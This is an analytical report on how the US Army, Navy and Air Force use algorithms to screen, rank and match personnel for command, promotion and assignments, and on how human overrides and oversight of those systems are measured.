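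The Army could have learned more from the results of the 18 walk-ons at Fort Knox. Historically, about 85% of officers assessed have passed, so if around 15 of the 18 also passed, the algorithm had excluded people about as good as those it kept. But those results would cover only officers whom a general was willing to back. To learn about the rest, the Army would have had to invite some of them at random, because it can't know how officers would have performed without assessing them.

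Newton and Masaitis suggest a quicker check: the board would keep scoring 10% to 20% of the records by hand. For 300 excluded officers, that is 30 to 60 files, or one to two hours of reading at the old board's pace. The check would show whether the algorithm's scores still matched those of human readers, but not whether the human scores were correct.

### The wording of intelligence officers' evaluations

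Rampy attributed the 30 omissions to the different wording some branches use in evaluations. The model had learned which phrases went with high scores across the Army, and a strong military intelligence officer's evaluation apparently didn't contain enough of them.

Malejko's team left each officer's branch, race and gender out of the model's inputs and used them only afterwards to check for bias. The model still treated branches differently, because the comments differed between branches. Leaving out the branch may even have made the problem worse, since the model could not learn how praise is worded in a particular branch, such as intelligence, and had to apply one vocabulary to everybody.

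A high average can hide this kind of fault. If one branch supplied 5% of the evaluations, the model could be off by more than half a point on 70% of them and still score 96.5% overall, as long as it made no such errors elsewhere. Comparing results by branch, as the team did, was the right way to find the problem, but officials haven't said whether the team found it that way or whether somebody in the branch noticed that colleagues were missing.

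The fault probably didn't affect all intelligence officers equally. The Army personnel message for the next cycle, *MILPER Number 24-149* (2024), says the Army sets the invitation list by comparing past performance with each branch's requirements. If it did the same in 2023, taking half a point off every intelligence officer's score would not have changed their order within the branch or who was invited. Either the wording hurt some of them more than others, or officers in different branches faced the same cut-off.

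The omissions later fell to a handful, and Rampy credited retraining. That is plausible, since more examples could fix this fault. But the count includes only omissions that people found, so it would also fall if the branches checked the list less carefully as they came to trust it. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters spent less time on each application when their tool was better. Retraining was also harder once the early boards ended, because the Job Performance Panel then scored only officers who had passed the assessment. Any new human scores for weaker files would have had to come from elsewhere.

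A commander who searches for skills could encounter the same fault. The best fibre-optic technician for the port may come from a unit whose supervisors write "restored trunk lines", while the software searches for "network repair". The Army had career managers who knew their officers by name, but nobody at the port would be able to notice the omission.

### An override from the top

In the same 2023 cycle, senior officers overrode the assessment for one candidate. *Army Secretary Fires 4-Star General Who Meddled in Promotion of Unfit Subordinate* (2024) describes the inspector general's findings. The candidate, a lieutenant colonel who worked for Gen. Charles Hamilton, ranked in the bottom 1% of the 811. A panel of five generals interviewed candidates from behind a curtain to avoid bias, and all five voted against certifying her. Hamilton asked for a second panel. She got one within two days,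 although the rules required a year's wait, and failed again.

Hamilton then wrote to the chief of staff, Gen. Randy George, that the officer had not competed on an equal footing. George, who had final authority over the list, directed that she be added, and she was ranked 100th. The inspector general found that neither George nor another general involved had pressed Hamilton for a justification. After Military.com reported the story, the Army secretary removed the officer from the list and later fired Hamilton.

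Task & Purpose's *Army program that includes peer reviews ahead of command selection* reports that an Army spokeswoman said the program had "withstood attempted interference". Her description is generous, because the panels withstood the interference but the person with final authority did not, and the correction came from outside.

The algorithm played no part in George's decision, but the case is relevant to how the Army counts its corrections. The 18 walk-ons needed a general's endorsement, and in this case a general endorsed someone who had received about ten votes against. A count of overrides does not distinguish a career manager who spots a real omission from a general who wants a favour.

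Investigators also found that Hamilton had extended the period in which he oversaw the officer's evaluations and had given her the highest marks allowed. The model uses only what raters write and which boxes they tick. A supervisor who inflates an evaluation can raise an officer's score before the software runs, and nobody will record it as an override.

### After the assessment program

The Army cancelled CAP in early September 2025 after an August review, Army Times (2025) reports. It returned to boards that read files and produce the order of merit list directly, and said that earlier CAP results would not be considered. In May, *MILPER Number 25-168* (2025) had announced the usual invitation step for colonels, with an assessment planned for October.

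AutoCSL was built to screen files for invitations to the assessment, so it lost that job when the assessment was cancelled. It is unclear whether software still screens files for the command boards. In October 2025, a month after the cancellation, Rampy spoke about an algorithm that had been improving every year. *MILPER Number 26-009* (2026) records that the chief of staff approved the new order of merit lists for most colonels and lieutenant colonels on 12 January 2026, with a separate approval for acquisition officers.

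Boards again have many files and little time, so they have the same incentive as before to use an algorithm to screen them. But being screened out would now matter more, because the file is the main evidence. Under CAP, an officer who got past the file stage could make up for dull evaluations over five days of tests. If an algorithm trained on old board scores removes the weaker files and a board ranks the rest from the same short comments, the human review adds no new information about any officer.

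### Enlisted boards and the promise of an override

The Army has also extended the idea to its promotion boards for noncommissioned officers (NCOs), the enlisted leaders from sergeant upwards. These boards review thousands of records, and Rampy complained that they must give a merit score even to soldiers who have no realistic chance of promotion. In the pilot that officials described in October 2025, software checks whether soldiers have the required schooling and job history. The Army's algorithm also scores evaluation reports.

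The power to identify a missing course is very different from the power to decide that a soldier is "not really competitive", Malejko's phrase for the people the Army hopes to screen out. A clerk can confirm that a course is missing, and a soldier who has taken it can produce the certificate. Competitiveness is a judgement, so a soldier has no document that disproves it.

Malejko, by then a colonel, promised that humans would be part of every step and could "override whatever the computer's decision may have been." MeriTalk also reports that a team reviews each step of the AI's recommendation. How much this protects a soldier depends on whether anyone opens the files the software removes. Board members can't do so if they see only the competitive group, and the screen's purpose is to limit them to that group.

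Suppose the software screens out 2,000 soldiers and 20 of them should have stayed. Reading all 2,000 files at two minutes each would take 67 hours, erasing most of the time the software saves. Reading a 10% sample would take under seven hours and find about two of the 20. That would be enough to warn the Army of a problem, but the other 18 would remain excluded unless the Army then searched for them. A sergeant is also less likely than a lieutenant colonel to know a three-star general, so a walk-on rule copied from 2023 would help very few soldiers.

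The pilot's safeguards against bias include having the software ignore names, ranks and branches. The trouble with the intelligence officers gave the Army reason to know that ignoring the branch is not enough. Comparing how many soldiers the software removes from each branch would be a better test for bias.

### Why officer promotions need Congress

Officials said in October 2025 that the Army would need additional authority from Congress before it used the software on officer boards, and that it would request that authority if the enlisted pilot succeeded. The Army had not needed additional authority to screen officers for command, because CAP was its own program and the chief of staff controlled the list. Promotion is different because board members must certify that they carefully considered every officer's record.

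Congress could grant the authority narrowly, letting software set aside officers who do not meet a fixed requirement, with a human confirming each case. It could also grant it more broadly, letting a score replace the board's reading of the weakest files. The Army's evidence better supports the narrow version. Its best-known figure, 96.4%, measures agreement with human scores on single evaluations, and in at least one year the algorithm built on that result left out dozens of officers whom the Army then decided to invite.

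The Air Force is experimenting more cautiously with its officer promotion boards, at least as its leaders describe it. In May 2026 its senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, said the service was automating parts of the boards' work in the background and was "not letting AI pick" officers, Military Times reports. The aim is to make each record easier for a human to take in. But Wolfe also mentioned screening and ranking for promotion boards, according to the same report, and those uses go well beyond making records easier to read.

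The Air Force has had the means to go further for some time. Besides the special operations test, RAND's *The Personnel Records Scoring System* describes using the text of performance reports to predict which officers would be promoted to lieutenant colonel and colonel. Newton and Masaitis found that their network and the human board both scored officers from some aircraft communities higher than others, though they note that an officer's community doesn't necessarily indicate performance. If a board received files in the network's order, the kinds of officers it had favored in the past would be listed first.

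Army officials are also looking at similar tools for finding soldiers with particular skills, such as a language or a technical specialty, for missions outside their usual jobs. This task resembles the port commander's problem much more than choosing battalion commanders does. It also has less data to train on, because AutoCSL learned from some 300,000 evaluations in a common format, and there is no comparable archive of scores for port repair work.

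## Assignment marketplaces: what is recorded about recommendations and choices

GigEagle already searches for people with particular skills for short missions, at least among reservists. It is one of several US military marketplaces where units describe the posts they need to fill, people describe their skills or preferences, and software helps match them. The commander who needs someone doesn't always see the software's suggestions, and in some of these systems someone else makes the choice.

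| System | Who receives the software's output | Who chooses | Published figures on departures from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigEagle | The manager who posted the job, and reservists looking for one | The manager, if the reservist agrees and a supervisor approves | None |
| Navy Project Compass | The sailor | A Navy personnel official | None for officials, only for sailors' applications |
| Air Force Talent Marketplace | The assignment team | The assignment team, using both sides' preferences | None |
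| Army officer marketplace | A career manager | The career manager, subject to senior leaders' approval | About 5% to 10% of officers moved after the match in a 2019 trial |

The Army's software combines the stated preferences of officers and units. It doesn't predict how well anyone would do the job, so even the one published rate doesn't describe how people respond to an AI's assessment of a candidate.

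### Posting a job on GigEagle

Kirchoff writes in *GigEagle unlocks talent across Joint Force, rolls out to Air Force Reserve* that any service member or civilian employee of the Defense Department can post a job, or "gig", but only reservists and National Guard members can apply. GigEagle describes gigs as voluntary and usually lasting between four hours and 90 days, so the port repair would just fit.

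The commander, or someone on the staff, starts by "calibrating" the gig with skills, job titles, experience and a location. Gig Eagle recommends entering three to 15 preferred skills, no more than one required skill, and three to five "ideal candidates", people who have done similar work well. If Sergeant Okafor is unavailable this year, the commander can enter her as an example and the software will favour people with similar backgrounds. This lets the commander use knowledge that is hard to express as a list of skills, but it may also fill the top of the results with people who resemble last year's team.

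Managers in a hurry can copy the criteria from someone else's similar gig, so a mistake like the port's satellite line could spread from mission to mission.

GigEagle runs on a platform from Eightfold, a recruitment software company. Eightfold says its machine-learning model compares the job with the candidate's profile and scores the match from 0 to 5 in half-point steps. On GigEagle, the manager can see how skills, job title, experience and similarity to the ideal candidates contributed to the score. Kirchoff reports that the AI also infers skills a person may have but hasn't listed. This could help a capable technician whose profile has little detail, but the commander would need to confirm the inferred skills because the technician hasn't claimed them.

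The Eightfold scale has only 11 possible values, which is coarse for a large pool. In one search for a software developer, GigEagle found 197 candidates, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD's GigEagle Uses AI to Solve Tech Talent Challenges*. At least 18 of them would have had the same score. A manager who picks the twelfth name over the third may not be departing from the software's assessment, because both candidates could have the same score.

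GigEagle lets managers contact people who haven't applied, look someone up by name, compare candidates side by side and hold interviews. Eightfold says users can hire anyone they choose, whatever the score. GigEagle therefore gives a mission owner more of the six powers than most systems do. The main limit is that managers can read reviews from a candidate's earlier gigs only after moving that candidate to the interview stage. They choose whom to interview based on the profile and the score, so they could pass over a reservist with an ordinary profile and an excellent review.

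Gig Eagle tells managers to look at some of the highest- and lowest-ranked people and to recalibrate if they disagree with the results. This is sensible because correcting a bad requirement helps every candidate it affected. But as with the port commander's reruns, much of the disagreement is never recorded as an override.

Late in the process, the supervisor decides whether to release the reservist but does not change any rating. GigEagle's *FAQ & Support* says that the system stores the supervisor's details and sends an email only when the reservist may receive an offer. The reservist must then obtain approval. Approval, orders and funding are all handled outside the platform, so GigEagle may have no record of why a chosen engineer never arrived.

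GigEagle's published results are counts of use. The Defense Innovation Unit's *GigEagle and the DoD's Agile Talent Ecosystem Receives Scaling Investment from CDAO* (2024) reported that, eight months after launch, the platform had more than 4,500 users and "dozens of hiring managers" had found the right people. Eightfold also had an outside firm complete a bias audit of its matching model in March 2026. Neither the counts nor an audit of scores can show how often managers pass over the best-scoring person, or how the people they choose perform. An early override rate would also have been very imprecise, because there were only dozens of placements. If managers had departed from the ranking in 10 of 40 placements, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 13% to 41%.

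### Agents that would act before the commander does

GigEagle had more than 10,000 users when its director, Brig. Gen. Michael McGinley, described a more ambitious plan in DefenseScoop's *What's next for the Pentagon's AI-enabled GigEagle talent matching tool* (2025). He called the concept, "talent integration for mission execution", aspirational. A commander would enter only the problem. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, would break it into parts such as logistics, cybersecurity and regional expertise, and then contact people.

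Suppose the port commander types, "Restore the port's communications within ninety days." An agent might divide the work into cable repair, switch configuration and network security, with two people for each. It would then decide which skills count for each role, whom to approach, what to tell them and how long to wait for a reply. If it writes to 40 people and 15 answer within two days, the commander may see the best ten of those 15. A technician who was at sea without email would be missing from the list, regardless of ability.

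The commander could still choose freely among the ten, reject them all or ask for more. But the agent would have defined the roles, and the candidates would be people it had contacted who had answered quickly.

An agent could also break a problem down into roles better than a staff officer who copies last year's request. It might notice that the switches need a power supply and add an electrician whom everyone else forgot. McGinley's outline goes straight from breaking down the problem to contacting people. An approval step between the two would let the commander catch a missing role while it is still easy to add. Reading a list of three roles and their requirements takes a few minutes. Once the messages go out, reservists may already be asking their supervisors for time off, and changing the requirement means turning volunteers away. The agent would also need to keep a list of the people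 it contacted who did not reply, or there would be no record that they were screened out.

### Recommendations that go to sailors

The Navy's Project Compass gives its advice to the sailor looking for a job. Enlisted sailors move about every three years and apply for billets (specific military posts) on the MyNavy Assignment website. A Navy official called a detailer selects the sailor for each billet and issues the orders.

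Before each application period, the U.S. Navy's Compass scores the available billets against a sailor's qualifications, experience and stated preferences, and emails the best matches. It lists up to 14 billets when the matches are strong and as few as three when they are weak. Sailors may apply for any, all or none. The Navy states that Compass "does not make assignment decisions" and that this authority remains with the detailer.

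Compass can still change the detailer's options. Suppose it recommends the same shore billet in San Diego to 30 technicians, and all of them apply for it but none applies for a repair ship. The detailer can choose among 30 people for the shore billet but has to fill the repair ship job with someone who didn't ask for it. Even a detailer who never sees the recommendations works with applications that they influenced.

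Some detailers work with a different score. Under the Advance to Position programme, sailors who have passed the exam for the next paygrade apply for billets at that level and advance when they report. The Navy scores their applications on performance evaluations, education, warfare qualifications and other factors, according to Military Times' *Navy's billet-based advancement shift leaves nuclear sailors on separate path* (2026). This score would be a better starting point than Compass for a study of whether detailers defer to a ranking.

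### What the 42.25% measures

In February 2026, 8,018 of 11,947 eligible sailors applied for a billet, according to Navy figures. Of those applicants, 3,388 applied for at least one billet that Compass had recommended, which is 42.25% of applicants and 28% of all eligible sailors.

The 42.25% figure describes what sailors asked for before any detailer made a selection. It would be the same whether detailers gave all 3,388 sailors a recommended billet or gave none of them one. To study the detailers, the Navy would need to record who applied for each billet, what information the detailer saw about each applicant, and whom the detailer chose.

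It isn't a clean measure of the sailors' deference either. Compass uses their own preferences, so a sailor who wants to live in San Diego will probably receive San Diego billets that he would have applied for without the email. The words "at least one" also make agreement easy to achieve. Suppose a sailor can apply for any of 60 billets, Compass recommends ten, and the sailor picks three at random without opening the email. The chance that at least one of the three is a recommended billet is:

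1 − (50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58) ≈ 0.43

That is almost exactly the Navy's figure, so 42.25% is hard to interpret without knowing how many billets each sailor could have sought. The calculation doesn't show that Compass had no effect, because real sailors don't choose at random and the number of billets differs between occupations. The Navy could measure the effect by generating recommendations for everyone, withholding the emails from a random tenth of sailors, and comparing how often each group applied for the billets Compass had picked for them.

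Comparing one application period with an earlier one is a poor substitute, because the periods differed in length and in the billets available. If one lasted a week and the next lasted two, more sailors would probably have applied in the second, and each would have had time to apply for more billets, even without Compass.

In *AI-powered tool helps Navy talk thousands of sailors out of leaving*, a Navy official made a stronger claim for Compass, telling Navy Times that sailors who receive recommendations make three applications while others make two. But Compass excludes several occupations, including musicians, nuclear specialists and special warfare operators. If many of the sailors without recommendations are in those occupations, they may apply for fewer billets because fewer are open to them.

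Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy for manpower, said 40% more sailors were deciding to stay for a second term (DefenseScoop, *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management*, 2026). He credited the extra attention, which made sailors feel the Navy had a career in mind for them. He may well be right, but a friendly email from a person might have the same effect, and a higher rate of staying wouldn't show that the recommended billets were good.

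### Family needs, and what kind of software Compass is

Compass does not account for several family circumstances, including a relative with special medical or educational needs, a spouse who is also in the military, and a child who needs to finish high school in one place. The Navy leaves these to the detailing process.

A detailer may therefore have to refuse a sailor the billet that Compass ranked highest. Refusing is correct if, for example, the sailor's daughter needs a specialist hospital and the nearest one is 2,000 miles from the new post. This is another "broken leg" case, but the designers anticipated it and assigned a person to handle it. Any future count of detailers' departures from Compass would need to separate these cases from disagreements about who suits the job.

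The Navy has described Compass as rule-based in some places and as machine learning in others. It has publicly explained that billets in a sailor's preferred location score higher if location is the sailor's top priority, which sounds like a set of rules. Kohlmann's references to AI and to "psychographic profiles" of what sailors want suggest something more elaborate. Both descriptions could be accurate if the tool has changed or has several parts.

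If a written rule gives a billet a low score, a detailer can trace the score to a missing qualification. A model that learned from past assignments might score the billet low because few people with the sailor's background have held it, and there may be no mistake for the sailor to correct.

### The Air Force may not need a ranking

Air Force assignment teams used to match officers to posts with colored sticky notes on a whiteboard. Officers can now state which posts they want in the service's Talent Marketplace, and "position owners", the officials with a post to fill, can state which officers they want. The National Academies' *Strengthening U.S. Air Force Human Capital Management* (2021) reported that an algorithm combined the two sets of preferences into a preliminary match, which assignment teams then modified. It is unclear how widely the Air Force kept using the algorithm, because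 three years later researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, recommended that it experiment with one like it.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) also proposes machine-learning recommendations for all three parties. Officers would see suggested posts, while position owners and assignment teams would see suggested candidates. The system would make separate recommendations for an officer's development, performance and job satisfaction instead of giving one overall score.

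Separate recommendations for performance and development would show people what they are trading off. Suppose Major Lindqvist is the best candidate for a logistics post on expected performance, while Major Farah would learn the most from it. A position owner who chooses Lindqvist follows the software on performance and departs from it on development, so reporting a single agreement rate would make little sense. An overall score would hide that tradeoff in a weight that somebody set earlier.

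In the proposed design, people would contribute at many points before the final choice. The system would depend on information from them about officers' qualifications, each position and past preferences, and they could then apply knowledge that was not in the model. The early contributions may matter more than the final choice, since a badly described job affects the ranking of every candidate.

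Calkins and colleagues also found that most officers, position owners and assignment teams might have too few options in a single cycle to need personalized recommendations. A position owner who spends ten minutes on each file can read eight candidates' files in 80 minutes. Ranking the candidates would save little of that time and might bias the owner towards the software's ranking.

The pool is small partly because the Air Force first decides which officers are due to move. Calkins and colleagues suggest that recommendations could support a more flexible system, in which the service picks officers for rotation when a move would help them develop. A position owner might then have several hundred possible candidates, too many to read every file. The case for a ranking therefore depends on personnel policy as much as on the software's accuracy.

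The National Academies' account also describes how an algorithm could search the assignments, after people have modified them, for groups of officers who would all prefer to swap posts and are qualified to do so. If Lindqvist and Farah each had the other's favourite post, the assignment team could consider the exchange, although it might not please the position owners. This would reverse the usual arrangement, in which people check the software's work.

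### How the Army matches officers to posts

Since 2017, the U.S. Army has used an online marketplace to match most officers to posts. The Army's *Officers* explains that a distribution chief first determines which jobs will be available. Officers then rank the jobs, and units read résumés, hold interviews and rank the officers. A deferred acceptance algorithm combines the rankings, and career managers at Human Resources Command review the result.

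Take three captains and three posts, with these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain Adeyemi | Texas | Georgia | Alaska |
| Captain Brook | Texas | Alaska | Georgia |
| Captain Castillo | Georgia | Texas | Alaska |
| Unit in Texas | Castillo | Brook | Adeyemi |
| Unit in Georgia | Adeyemi | Castillo | Brook |
| Unit in Alaska | Adeyemi | Brook | Castillo |

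The computer enters each captain for his or her first choice. Adeyemi and Brook both apply to Texas, which provisionally keeps Brook, whom it ranked higher, while Georgia keeps Castillo. Adeyemi goes to Georgia next. Georgia prefers Adeyemi and drops Castillo, who moves on to Texas. Texas prefers Castillo and drops Brook, who goes to Alaska. Nobody is left to place, so Castillo gets Texas, Adeyemi gets Georgia and Brook gets Alaska.

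Brook would rather have the Texas post, but the unit there prefers the officer it has. The same is true of every other post that a captain would prefer to their own. Economists call such a match stable. An officer has "justified envy" if they prefer another post to their own and the unit there ranked them above the person who got it.

Now suppose the Alaska job involves training other officers and Brook lacks the qualification for it. The career manager swaps Brook with Adeyemi, which sends Brook to Georgia. The swap was necessary, but two captains, Adeyemi and Castillo, now have a reason to feel cheated, because both wanted Georgia more than the posts they now have and Georgia ranked both of them above Brook.

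### When career managers depart from the match

*An Experimental Evaluation of Deferred Acceptance* (Davis, Greenberg and Jones, 2023) reports a trial of this system with the Army in late 2019. The trial covered 9,577 officers in 115 markets, each for one rank and occupation. Career managers in randomly chosen markets used the algorithm, and those in the other markets matched officers by hand.

Managers who used the algorithm placed officers with special circumstances, such as a spouse in the Army, before running it. These officers were typically about 10% of a market. The managers then reviewed the algorithm's result and moved roughly 5% to 10% of officers, or four to eight people in a market of average size, mainly to make sure that officers were qualified and to meet other Army needs. Lobbying by officers probably didn't cause these moves, because officers didn't see their match until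 it was final.

Counting only the changes made after the algorithm ran understates how much the managers decided. About 46% of matches were between an officer and a unit that had ranked each other first. In the markets assigned to use the algorithm, it seems to have directly determined roughly another 28%. Managers placed the remaining quarter or so of officers in some other way, partly because some markets that were supposed to use the algorithm did not.

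The algorithm reduced the share of officers with justified envy by 3.2 percentage points, from 9.6%. Managers made about a third fewer changes to each officer's match and finished 3.4 days sooner. Officers in markets that used the algorithm were 1.1 percentage points less likely to leave the Army within a year, but the difference had almost vanished after two years. The algorithm had no detectable effect on average performance ratings or promotions.

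Most of the benefit came in markets run by managers in their first year on the job, who made up just over half the career managers in the trial. In those markets, the algorithm raised the share of officers who stayed for a year by 1.9 percentage points and the share who were promoted by 2.9 points. This suggests that a sound starting match can make up for some lack of experience, though the experienced managers may have differed in other ways.

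The trial can't show whether the managers' departures from the match improved anything, because Davis and colleagues randomly assigned the algorithm but managers chose which officers to move. An officer moved out of a training job for lack of a qualification might have done the job well.

### What the unit's commander controls

A career manager's override can reduce a commander's authority. If a brigade commander ranks Adeyemi first and the algorithm recommends the same match, a manager who sends Adeyemi elsewhere overrules both the commander and the software. On GigEagle, by contrast, the mission owner or someone acting for the mission owner decides whether to depart from the ranking. An override rate from one system is therefore not evidence of commanders' independence in the other.

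When the first marketplace under the current process closed in December 2019, the general in charge said a brigade commander "picks his or her entire slate of officers", according to Army Times' *Almost half of officers match to their top job choice* (2019). He also said officers' preferences counted for more. The trial's results fit the second statement better, since only about 70% of units received an officer they had ranked at all.

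Units that don't rank every officer leave the rest of the ranking to the Army. U.S. Army Human Resources Command's *Interviews are over, preferences have been made* (2022) describes a separate algorithm that filled in missing preferences that year using factors such as career progression and technical skills. This is the closest the marketplace comes to an AI-ranked list. If a commander ranks only five of 80 officers, software orders the other 75, and the commander probably doesn't see the result.

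Commanders and officers have also settled matches before the algorithm runs by agreeing to rank each other first. Davis and colleagues detected this in units with several identical jobs. If a unit has five such jobs and ranks an officer first for one of them, an officer with no inside knowledge should pick that job about a fifth of the time. Officers picked the matching job far more often than chance would predict. Only 69% said after the market closed that they had truthfully reported their first choice.

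A deal of this kind gives the commander real influence that will not appear in a count of overrides, because the algorithm confirms the deal. It may make good use of the commander's knowledge if the commander and the officer have talked at length and suit each other, but it also favours officers who know whom to call.

Prueitt (2026), a recent career manager, describes in *From Participation to Domination* how reviews midway through the market and after it closes alter or remove posts, sometimes after interviews have finished. In a survey of more than 130 officers, 46% felt that units were not genuine with them. Some of those units may have described a job honestly before a review removed it.

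The commander regains some control when the officer arrives. Army orders assign an officer to a unit and a location but not to a particular job, so the unit can put the officer in any open role that suits their rank and occupation. An officer whom the algorithm matched to a planning post may end up running the motor pool, and Human Resources Command would still count the match as a success.
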